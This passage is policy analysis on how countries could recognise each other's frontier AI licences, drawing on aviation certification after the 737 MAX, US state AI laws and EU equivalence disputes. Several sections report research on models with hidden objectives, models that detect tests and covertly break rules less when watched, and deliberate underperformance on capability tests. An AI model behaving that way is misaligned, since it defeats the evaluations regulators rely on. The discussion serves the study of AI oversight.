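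The FAA had allowed Boeing employees to carry out part of the certification on its behalf. AIN (2019) reported the review's finding that the FAA's "limited involvement" and inadequate awareness of MCAS left it unable to judge properly what Boeing proposed to do. Some Boeing staff doing this work had faced "undue pressures". Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the project had too few FAA specialists. The documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete system. Because the FAA did not understand the danger, it could hardly have warned EASA about it.

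According to Hart's covering letter, MCAS was relatively benign when Boeing designed it for certain high-speed turns, but became much more aggressive when Boeing adapted it for low speeds. Hart asked whether poor communication had kept people from seeing the consequences, but did not claim to have proved that it had.

The rules were also part of the problem. When a manufacturer modifies an old design, the FAA reassesses the parts that change and the areas they affect, while the rest can stay under older rules. The 737 MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of requirements, some dating from 1967. The review found that the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes or how pilots would cope with them. Hart warns in his letter that, as systems become more complex, an aircraft that complies with every applicable rule is not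 necessarily safe.

Developers often modify approved AI models too. A developer might give a model a web browser, then a longer memory, then the ability to run code, and each could count as a small change. A host that accepted them one by one might never review the resulting system. The host should probably require the home regulator to retest the whole system after a certain number of changes or a fixed period.

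### EASA's own review and the slow return of trust

According to GTP (2021), a Greek travel news service, EASA set four conditions for the MAX to fly again in Europe. Investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently. EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory. It also had to complete its own, wider design review. Flight crews had to be adequately trained.

The wider review covered the entire flight control system and, according to EASA's report, identified a risk unrelated to the MCAS software. A fault in one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The existing wiring rules should have eliminated this risk during the original certification. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could return to service. EASA also used a simulator to test a cockpit procedure for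 unreliable speed readings, found that it gave crews too much to do, and had it rewritten.

A second review can therefore catch what the first one missed, particularly if the second regulator looks beyond the known fault. EASA's review took more than 20 months. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021, ending a ban that Reuters' *Boeing 737 MAX safe to return to service in Europe, regulator says* (2021) put at 22 months.

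Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, said the agency had carried out its own flight tests and simulator sessions and "did not rely on others", as quoted in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). That was slightly overstated. According to a footnote in EASA's report, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure case because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

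Ky also told the European Parliament that the Safety Agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in American projects, and that EASA would now take a more independent role. Two Republican members of Congress asked whether this would violate the agreement. Steve Dickson, who led the FAA, replied that a regulator may always apply extra scrutiny, but that such an agreement limits what it can reasonably insist on (AIN's *Dickson*).

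Both men had a case, because Article 15 lets each side choose its own level of protection, but under the working manual, the home agency is supposed to challenge any part of a work plan that goes beyond the agreed criteria. The simplest way for EASA to look more closely within the rules was to add safety emphasis items. In September 2021 it added one on systems that artificially improve an aircraft's stability, such as MCAS. The item lets EASA and the manufacturer agree early which functions count, so a similar system should be harder to miss in future.

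The agencies also changed the wording of a basic principle of the manual. In FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2017), a "finding" that one agency made under the other's rules was as valid as one the other made itself. The edition in force since November 2023 refers to a "recommendation for a finding", which suggests the host keeps the final decision. The practical effect is probably small, because the host still relies on the home agency for everything outside the work plan.

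EASA became more cautious about some American products but simplified its review of others. *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft* (Daeschler, 2024), a letter from EASA's certification director to the FAA, set out a lighter process for gliders, balloons, and simple small aeroplanes and helicopters. For most of these projects, the host reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and the noise and emissions data. The agencies plan to reconsider after two years of experience whether even this much review is needed. Aircraft with electric or hybrid engines do not qualify, regardless of size.

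By March 2026, relations had improved. EASA's current director, Florian Guillermet, told the Reuters journalists Hepher and Plucinska that the agencies were working as "trustful partners" and that there was no sign of the FAA neglecting its duties. President Trump had threatened to decertify Canadian business jets two months earlier, and Guillermet may have wanted to calm things down. EASA's list of subjects to examine on large American aircraft still ran to 20 pages, but both sides continued to use the agreement seven years after the crashes.

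### Accepting tests that the developer ran

Under Article 4(C), the United States and the EU must treat the delegation systems they had in 2011 as equivalent. If the FAA authorises a Boeing employee to find that a part complies, EASA must give that finding the same validity as one by an FAA official. The FAA likewise accepts findings from design organisations that EASA has approved. European acceptance of the MAX therefore depended partly on the judgement of Boeing employees, although Boeing had a financial interest in selling the aircraft.

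A similar clause would matter more for AI than most of the agreement's other provisions. Suppose an American regulator lets a developer test its own model for help with pathogens and then issues a licence. A Canadian regulator that accepts the licence also accepts the developer's test, perhaps without knowing who ran it. If Britain accepts the licence as well, three governments have approved the model but only the developer has tested it, so the extra approvals add almost no protection.

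But refusing all delegated tests would be a mistake. Developers know their models best and have the computers to run large tests, while most regulators have too few specialists. The joint review recommended examining how to improve communication and make the FAA's delegation process less bureaucratic. It did not recommend abandoning delegation. Refusing delegated tests would also leave a host with almost nothing to accept from the EU, where developers assess their own models.

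A recognition agreement for AI could instead require each licence to state who designed, ran and paid for every important test. The host could accept a developer's results on minor risks but insist that officials or independent evaluators test for catastrophic ones. It should also have the right to question the developer's testers directly. Article 13 already gives aviation regulators a version of this right by committing each side to help the other gain "unimpeded access" to the companies it regulates.

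The most useful part of Article 4(C) to copy is its last sentence, which requires any delegation system created after 2011 to go through confidence-building measures first. All delegation in AI licensing is new, so no host should recognise any of it automatically. This includes the private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills. They would be more independent than a developer's own staff, but a verifier that depends on a handful of large developers for its income could face pressures like those at Boeing.

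### Slow designs and plentiful accident data

The FAA and EASA have years to learn about a new airliner. Almost five years passed between Boeing's application for the MAX and the FAA's approval. Even the streamlined route, with no technical review, allows up to 20 working days, or about four weeks, for a new certificate. The American AI framework gives the government access for only 30 days in total. AI regulators would therefore have to work at the same time and agree on their lists of concerns before a model arrived.

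Aviation regulators can also see whether their approvals were right. According to Hart's letter, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. At that rate, a fleet making 500,000 flights a year would have a fatal crash every five or six years. Two crashes of a new aircraft type within five months were therefore a clear warning, and investigators could examine the wreckage and flight recorders to learn what caused them.

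AI regulators have no comparable rate. Nobody knows how many attempts to misuse a model would be normal, and a criminal who gets useful help from one will not report it. A regulator could approve dangerous models for years and look competent, as long as nothing terrible happened. EASA's trust in the FAA rests partly on decades of safe flights, but a host state would have to judge a foreign AI regulator mostly by watching that regulator's evaluators work. The right to join audits would therefore matter more than it does in aviation.

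AI regulators can repeat each other's tests more easily than aviation regulators can. EASA needed test pilots, a simulator and Boeing's cooperation to check the MAX for itself. A host regulator with access to a model can rerun many of the home regulator's automated tests in a few days, at modest cost, and compare the results. It could do this for every new frontier model and choose which tests to rerun without telling the developer. The home state would have to let it use the model before release, with the same safeguards switched off as in the original tests.

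## What an equivalence test for frontier AI licences would compare

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have put an equivalence test for frontier AI into law. Each requires developers to report serious incidents and lets a state agency accept compliance with federal rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. These laws do not create licences, and their equivalence clauses apply only inside the United States, but they are the closest thing to a working model for a clause between countries.

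### The clauses in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's rules for reporting critical safety incidents. The document must set reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated document counts as complying with California's reporting duties for as long as it does so. The office must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions.

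The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an almost identical clause, but a developer on the federal route must send New York a copy of each federal incident report at the same time. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, federal compliance can also replace other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but only if the federal rules require independent audits comparable to those in Illinois and deal with catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way.

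| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency's role | May designate federal rules | May designate federal rules | Must designate federal rules |
| Duties that federal compliance can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, safety framework and audits |
| Extra condition | None | Copies of federal reports go to the state | Federal rules must require equivalent audits |
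| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

No agency appears to have designated anything yet. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a law firm's comparison of the three clauses, treats designation as a future step. There is little to designate, because the White House framework is voluntary and Congress has not passed any of the three federal bills. Yet the Illinois agency must designate "one or more" federal documents even if none qualifies.

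The FRONTIER Act would be a difficult first case for Illinois. Its July version requires annual audits only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, while Illinois requires them of any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal law. An official would have to decide whether the federal rules are substantially equivalent despite that gap, and the Illinois law gives no guidance on how to decide.

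The same federal rule can pass an equivalence test in one state and fail it in another. A ten-day reporting deadline would be stricter than California's but much looser than New York's or Illinois's. Countries assessing the same partner should expect the same problem, because each compares the partner's rules with its own.

All three clauses allow a state to designate a guidance document, which may be voluntary at federal level. Once a developer has chosen to follow it, failure to do so "shall constitute a violation" of state law, so the document binds any company that wants the benefit of it. This feature would be worth copying between countries. Canada could designate an American testing standard, for example, and a developer that chose to rely on it would be liable in a Canadian court for breaking it.

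Other features depend on the states belonging to one country. Congress can override state AI laws, and Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses may make a court less likely to find that Congress has implicitly done so. This gives states a reason to accept federal rules, but that reason would not apply to Canada. State officials can also expect federal agencies to protect their residents, whereas an American regulator has no duty to protect Canadians.

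Only one clause in the bills examined relies on foreign rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect developers from liability for certain disasters if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol of its own could qualify by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill does not require any Illinois official to check whether those requirements are equivalent or whether the European Commission enforces them. A host state should not copy this approach, because it is a weak basis for immunity from claims arising from a hundred deaths.

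Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) were more cautious. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a paper based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, they advised the British government to rely on "credible assurances" from foreign regulators where possible, while keeping the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. Deciding what makes an assurance credible is the hard part. The American state laws list most of the subjects a host would have to examine but set few standards for them.

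### Capability tests and pass marks

A host should separately compare what the home regulator measured and how bad the result had to be before it refused a licence. The state laws would not help much with either comparison. They require large developers to explain how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Two developers could therefore comply while tolerating very different levels of danger.

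The host would need to know the exact model version and settings tested, the tasks the evaluators set, and how much time and how many attempts they allowed. It would also need the raw results and the date the regulator set the pass mark. The date matters because a regulator under political pressure might choose a pass mark that the model had already met.

With the raw results, the host can apply a stricter limit without repeating the test. For example, novices might complete 10% of the steps in a laboratory exercise without a model and 25% with its help. If the home state allows models that raise the figure to at most 30%, and the host sets its maximum at 20%, the host can refuse this model using the home state's results. If the host received only a certificate marked "pass", it could not tell that the model exceeded the host's limit.

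Some secrecy about tests is reasonable. Developers may train a later model on published questions, deliberately or not, which makes its score less meaningful. Detailed questions about pathogens could also help someone make one. The host needs the home state's score and pass mark, but it doesn't need the questions if it can test the same model with its own secret questions and see whether the results are similar. For the classified American cyber benchmark, the host's staff might need security clearance to see the score or the pass mark.

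### Who did the testing, and what they could see

Of the three state laws, SB 315 has the most detailed rules on outside auditors. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, list the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe its methods.

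These would be sensible minimum conditions for an evaluator whose work a host accepts, but they don't address the commercial pressure on an evaluator that wants the developer to hire it again. The host should also ask how much of the evaluator's income comes from the developer and whether the regulator or the developer chose the evaluator. A regulator could reduce the pressure by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

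The Illinois audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, including the framework that the developer wrote. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as a safety audit of frontier models, but an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a poor framework. A host should treat such a report as evidence about the company's management and look elsewhere for evidence about the model.

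Access makes a large difference to what evaluators find. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a host that receives a clean report should find out which kind of access the evaluators had before giving the report much weight.

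Under the Illinois Act, auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. State officials see less. The developer sends them a report with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the Act entitles them to request only a redacted version. A foreign host would presumably get no more than that. It could instead ask for access on the auditors' terms, so that a few of its specialists could read the full file on site and tell their government whether the evidence supports the licence, without taking the evidence home.

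### Model weights and incident reports

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but none sets a minimum standard of protection. A host would want to know the results of simulated break-ins by an outside team, how many people can copy the weights, and how long the developer took to notice an attempted theft. A full report would help a thief, so the developer and the home state would have good reason to withhold details. The host might have to settle for a dated statement that an independent team had tested the defences against a named standard, plus a visit by its own security-cleared staff if the model were especially dangerous.

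Refusing a licence would not protect Canadians from a stolen American model, but Canada can give the developer a commercial reason to improve security everywhere by making good security a condition of recognition.

The host also needs to hear about incidents, and the existing definitions are narrow. Under all three laws, unauthorised access to weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could steal a developer's most powerful model, and the developer would have no duty under these provisions to report the theft until someone was injured or killed. According to the committee's analysis, California legislators limited some categories to events that cause actual harm in order to meet opponents' objections.

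Other kinds of harm generally count only if they result from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer to get around controls can also count without causing any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might therefore not have counted. A host that relied on reports under these laws could miss an event that should make it reconsider a licence.

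Even a reportable incident might not reach the host. California and Illinois let officials pass reports to their own legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies. Neither state's list includes foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator. The public will see only anonymised totals, which the agencies must publish each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

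A host could adopt New York's copying rule and require the developer to send it each incident report when it sends the report to the home regulator. The host would then not depend on a foreign official's willingness to share. The home state might still forbid the developer to disclose something on national security grounds. The host should therefore ask in advance which laws allow this, and suspend its reliance on a licence if it learns that the home state has used them to hide a serious incident.

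### Changes after approval

The state laws require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, but they let a large developer explain in its own framework how it decides which modifications count as substantial. A host that accepted this arrangement would let the company decide when its licence needed renewing.

To check whether a model has changed, the home regulator could publish a cryptographic hash of the approved weights, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one number in it is altered. Publishing the hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights. But comparing hashes would not reveal changes to the tools that a model can use or the instructions that the developer gives it, and customers who use a model over the internet cannot calculate the hash themselves. Someone would have to inspect the developer's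 servers, and the developer would have to log every change to the surrounding system.

The agreement could set measurable triggers for a new review. For instance, the developer might run the same short set of tests after every change, and the home regulator would conduct a new review if any score moved by more than an agreed amount. The host regulator would need the scores and a log of the changes. A developer may fairly object that a detailed log would reveal its research direction to competitors, but the host could keep the log confidential, and dates, affected functions and test results would usually be enough.

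### Whether the home state enforces its rules

The host must look at practice as well as law, as under the EU's essential equivalence test. It should ask how many applications the AI regulator received, refused and approved with conditions, and how many were withdrawn. It should also ask how many specialists worked on each application and for how long. A regulator that has never refused a model may be weak, or it may have persuaded developers to fix problems before it had to refuse. Withdrawn and amended applications, along with a few complete case files, would help the host tell which.

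The American states cannot yet provide much of a record. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois will not require audits until a year after that. California is also changing its rules. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, he announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). SB 53's equivalence clause covers only incident reporting, so federal compliance would not satisfy such standards unless California wrote a wider clause.

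Penalties are easier to compare but less informative. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, after legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers. New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations. Such fines are unlikely to change a decision about releasing a major model. The power to stop a release would matter much more, so a host should check whether the home regulator has that power and has been willing to use it against a large domestic company.

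### What joint testing has shown

National AI security institutes have tested models together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented claims that a supplied text did not support. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Their international network published two larger exercises in 2025, one of which tested models' safeguards in ten languages. In that exercise, safety varied between languages, and automated grading did not always match human judgement.

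The other 2025 exercise covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and included tests for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The institutes focused on how to run such tests rather than on the models' scores, because the methods were new. That was sensible, but it means none of the three exercises shows how often two regulators would make the same licensing decision.

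American and British evaluators also examined OpenAI's systems in 2025. The American team found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The British team submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. The teams were looking for different things, so neither necessarily missed what the other found. Still, a licence based on only one team's work would have relied on much less complete information.

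In joint testing, the host should copy the home regulator's test as exactly as possible to check whether the results are reliable, including the model version, tools, number of attempts and grading, but it should run different tests to find dangers that the home regulator overlooked. A host with limited staff might reasonably repeat a small sample of the home state's tests and spend the rest of its time on new ones.

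### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested creates a problem for both regulators. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked AI models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models were making this distinction more often.

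Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, and OpenAI found in 2025 that models secretly broke rules less often when they recognised that they were being tested than when they did not. A new kind of training cut such covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the test.

A certificate based on these results would therefore describe how a model behaves when it may recognise that it is being tested. The problem is most serious for tests of conduct. Capability tests are less affected because a model cannot demonstrate a skill it lacks, but it could deliberately underperform and so appear less dangerous than it is.

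The home regulator should report how often the model mentioned or otherwise appeared to detect the test, and whether its behaviour differed in those cases. This would not be conclusive, since a model may detect a test without any sign of it in its output. Evidence from ordinary use would be more convincing. Developers could let evaluators examine samples of real use with personal details removed, though privacy law may limit what can be shared abroad. Without such evidence, a second regulator that runs another easily detected test may be falsely reassured in the same way as the first.

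### When a second review is worth its cost

The value of a second review depends on how often each regulator misses an unsafe model and how much their misses overlap. In an example with invented figures, developers submit 40 models, two of which are unsafe. The home regulator misses 10% of unsafe models and the host regulator misses 20%.

| Reviews | Calculation | Expected number of unsafe models approved |
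|---|---|---|
| Home regulator alone | 2 × 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Host regulator alone | 2 × 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Both, with independent misses | 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Both, where the host misses half of what the home regulator missed | 2 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 0.1 |

If only one review is possible, the host should accept the home regulator's, because relying on its own would double the expected number of unsafe approvals. Doing both reviews is safer than doing either alone, but the gain depends heavily on how much the two regulators' misses overlap. Adding the host's review prevents an expected 0.16 unsafe approvals if the misses are independent, and 0.1 if they overlap as in the last row. To catch one unsafe model that the home regulator had missed, the host would have to carry out an average of 250 reviews if the misses are independent, or 400 if they overlap.

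At $2 million per review, catching each additional unsafe model would cost $500 million if the two reviews' misses are independent and $800 million if they overlap. Both figures are below the $1 billion in damage that the American state laws use to define a catastrophe. If every unsafe model caused that much damage, the second review would be worth paying for. If only one in ten did, the expected damage from each missed model would be $100 million, and the review would cost five to eight times what it saved. People who expect some models to threaten thousands of lives will reach a different answer from people who expect mostly fraud and hacking, even if they agree on the rest of the calculation.

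A second review catches more unsafe models when the home regulator is weaker. If the two regulators swapped places, so that the first missed 20% of unsafe models and the second 10%, the second would find about one additional unsafe model per 111 reviews if their misses were independent, or one per 133 with the same overlap as before. The assessment of the home regime should therefore determine how much the host reviews for itself.

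The host must also count the safe models that it wrongly blocks. If it rejected 5% of the 38 safe models in every 40 applications, it would block about two of them while catching at most 0.16 additional unsafe ones. Developers could correct some of these mistakes by providing more evidence, but customers would wait longer for useful products. A host could reduce this problem by questioning the home regulator about a bad result instead of automatically refusing the model.

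The host would catch considerably more unsafe models per review if it reviewed only the riskiest models, much as aviation regulators concentrate on novel features. If it could pick out eight of the 40 models and be sure that both unsafe ones were among them, it would catch one additional unsafe model in every 50 reviews instead of every 250. No real selection method would be that good, but even with an imperfect one, a second review of a model with new biological abilities could be worthwhile when a second review of every minor release would be wasteful.

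How much two regulators' errors overlap can matter more than how often each one errs. If two regulators each miss 20% of unsafe models and their errors are independent, 4% of unsafe models get past both, compared with 10% for two regulators that always miss the same 10%.

Nobody knows the real miss rates. A regulator could estimate its own by examining models in which researchers had planted flaws, as in Anthropic's experiment. Early estimates would be rough. A regulator that missed two of 20 planted flaws would have an estimated miss rate of 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But if both regulators examined the same models, they would learn whether they tend to miss the same flaws, and so whether a second review is likely to add much.

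## How trade and foreign policy enter recognition decisions

A government can refuse to recognise a foreign regulator's decisions, despite good evidence that the regulator does its job well, because it wants something else from that country. The EU did this to Switzerland's stock exchanges in 2019. A government can also threaten to cancel recognition in retaliation, as President Trump did to Canada's aircraft makers in January 2026, or recognise an ally whose rules fall short. Withholding recognition or threatening to cancel it mostly costs money, while recognising an ally with inadequate rules can let in dangerous products and attracts the fewest complaints of the three.

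### How the EU withheld equivalence from Swiss stock exchanges

Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to trade certain shares either on EU venues or on foreign venues that the European Commission has found equivalent. Shares in large Swiss companies traded in both Zurich and the EU, so without an equivalence decision EU firms would have had to stop buying them in Zurich. In December 2017 the Commission found Swiss exchanges equivalent, but only for one year. That same month it found exchanges in Australia, Hong Kong and the United States equivalent with no end date.

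Switzerland takes part in much of the EU's single market through about 120 bilateral agreements. The EU was pressing it to accept a framework agreement under which it would update some of them as EU law changed. Watson (2019), in *Brexit*, an article for the International Bar Association, reports that the Commission presented a draft in December 2018 and set a deadline of the end of June 2019. The Commission extended Switzerland's equivalence by six months to match that deadline, then let it lapse on 30 June because Switzerland had not agreed.

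In a response it had already prepared, the Swiss government banned EU venues from trading the shares of Swiss companies. The EU rule did not apply to shares that traded in the EU only irregularly and infrequently, so once the ban ended regular trading there, EU firms could lawfully keep buying those shares in Zurich. Watson quotes an exchange spokesman as saying that trading in Zurich rose by about 20% between June and July 2019.

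The harm was less visible. Loyens & Loeff, a law firm, lists higher average fees on some Swiss venues, an end to dual listings in Switzerland and the EU, and complications in cross-border takeovers. According to the State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), the government moved the ban into ordinary law in January 2024. In March 2024, the EU narrowed its trading rule to shares with an identification number from the European Economic Area, which most Swiss shares lack. Switzerland no longer needed the ban and lifted it for EU venues on 1 May 2025. The Commission still has not restored equivalence, and withholding it did not secure the treaty the Commission wanted.

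The EU had an argument for linking the two subjects, since a country that keeps its laws in step with EU law is more likely to stay equivalent. But the draft treaty covered five existing agreements, in areas such as air transport and farm products, and none dealt with stock exchanges. The Commission did not ask Australia or Hong Kong for a similar promise.

The link was closer for medical devices, where one of the five agreements provided for mutual recognition of conformity assessments. On 26 May 2021, Switzerland broke off the treaty talks. New EU rules on medical devices took effect the same day, and the EU declined to update the agreement to match them. Swiss manufacturers lost their recognition and had to appoint representatives inside the EU. This time Switzerland did not retaliate. It kept accepting European certificates unilaterally because it relies on imported devices. A country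 with no frontier AI developers of its own would be in much the same position if a developer's home state put pressure on it.

Recognition sometimes ends for technical reasons. In July 2019, the European Commission repealed its decisions on credit rating agencies for five countries, including Canada and Australia, because their rules no longer met standards that the EU had tightened in 2013. Those governments could compare their laws with the new standard and see what was missing, whereas Switzerland could not have regained equivalence by improving its stock exchange rules.

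### The American threat to Canadian aircraft

Bombardier of Montreal and the American company Gulfstream compete to sell long-range business jets, and each needs approval from the other's country. On 29 January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified four Gulfstream models. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft.

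Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* (2026) reports that the threat put at risk 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft in service on the American register, including 150 Global Express jets. Major American airlines relied on Canadian-made aircraft for many regional flights. CFJC Today's *Experts question U.S. president’s threat to decertify new Canadian planes* (2026) reports that the White House soon limited the threat to new aircraft. This spared the airlines but made no sense as a safety measure, since a jet in service would keep its approval while an identical one in the factory would lose it.

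The FAA, not the president, certifies aircraft. The FAA's head may revoke a certificate after an investigation finds that safety and the public interest require it, under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 44709*. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, and anyone substantially affected by the Board's order can then go to court, under a provision quoted in FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 44709*. The FAA had certified Bombardier's newest jet only the month before, so it would have struggled to explain why the jet was no longer safe.

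These protections are slow, though, and investors reacted without waiting for them, with Bombardier's shares falling about 6% the day after the announcement. The threatened tariff did not depend on a safety finding.

Canada had a technical reason to hesitate. The FAA had certified two of the models, the G700 and G800, under a temporary exemption that gave Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel system works properly when ice may form in it. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said in paNOW's *Fact File* (2026) that Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, had worried about fuel freezing in all four models. He added that its reviews had slowed because experienced staff had left and because, after the 737 MAX crashes, it stopped accepting American approvals without scrutiny.

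### Whether the pressure changed Canada's decision

Transport Canada approved all four jets within four weeks of the threat.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018–2025 | The FAA certifies the four Gulfstream models, one at a time |
| 10 December 2025 | Transport Canada approves a special condition for the G500 and G600 |
| 29 January 2026 | Trump threatens to decertify Canadian aircraft |
| 10 February 2026 | The FAA's head says the issues with Canada are resolved |
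| 15 February 2026 | Transport Canada certifies the G500 and G600 |
| 23 February 2026 | Transport Canada certifies the G700 and G800 |
| End of 2026 | Gulfstream's deadline to satisfy the FAA about ice in the G700 and G800 |

Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied getting involved in certification. But his department had said it wanted to resolve the matter safely "while maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). Market access should not affect a judgement about fuel systems. Five days before the first approvals, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told reporters that he expected them, CP24 (2026) reported. Regulators discuss timing with each other, so his remark does not prove that the governments had made a deal.

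Pressure might have made Transport Canada work faster without changing what it was willing to accept. This seems plausible for the G500 and G600. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026), an aviation blog post, notes that Transport Canada had approved a special condition on those jets' electrical power seven weeks before the threat, so their applications were already progressing.

The G700 and G800 are harder to explain this way, because Canada approved them before Gulfstream had given the FAA the required proof about ice. Transport Canada may have received test data that satisfied it, accepted the American exemption with the same deadline, or given in to the tariff threat. Gradek says the regulator's hesitation ended after the threat, but the main evidence for a connection is the order of events. Lethbridge News Now's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump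 tariff threat* (2026) reports that Richard Leblanc, a governance professor at York University, called on the regulator to disclose what had changed. That disclosure would be the best way to settle why Canada approved the jets.

The dispute continued after the approvals. In September, after wider trade talks collapsed, Trump threatened to ban sales of Bombardier aircraft unless the company built them in the United States. PBS NewsHour's *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier despite its extensive U.S. footprint* (2026) reported that both Kansas senators objected because Bombardier employs more than 1,200 people in their state. Trump dropped the threat in October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026). Bombardier's Kansas workforce probably protected the company more than Canada's approval of the Gulfstreams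 did.

### Politics inside approved decisions

A decision to grant recognition can also be political. *The European Commission's Equivalence Decisions for Third‑Country Central Counterparties* (De Houwer and De Smet, 2025) compares the EU's decisions on clearing houses in the United Kingdom, the United States and Switzerland. It examines how strictly the Commission applied its conditions on rules, supervision and access for European clearing houses.

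The Commission demanded near-identical requirements for the rules that help a clearing house survive its members' defaults, and it got them. The United Kingdom had kept EU law after leaving the EU. Switzerland had already modelled its rules on the EU's, and its central bank said that people should interpret them in the light of EU law. American clearing houses had to add the missing requirements to their internal rules.

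The Commission was far more relaxed about access for European clearing houses. The United States has no real recognition system, and access depends on policies that two agencies could change without new legislation. The Commission accepted this because European firms could gain access in practice. It also accepted a temporary British regime that it had criticised for creating legal uncertainty. De Houwer and De Smet call the Commission a "negotiator with two faces", rigid on some conditions and pragmatic on others. They conclude that the system protects financial stability but leaves firms unsure what will happen to them.

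The study covers only three of the 23 jurisdictions with such decisions, and all three were successful, so it cannot show how often politics has kept a country out. Some of its evidence comes from interested parties, such as a Swiss banking lobbyist who told a British parliamentary committee that applicants depend on the Commission's "mercy". The comparison is most useful for showing where the Commission was flexible. The Commission was sensible to be flexible about access for European firms but strict about protection against losses. It was also less strict about supervision, which is more worrying because enforcement of the American clearing houses' internal rules depends on it.

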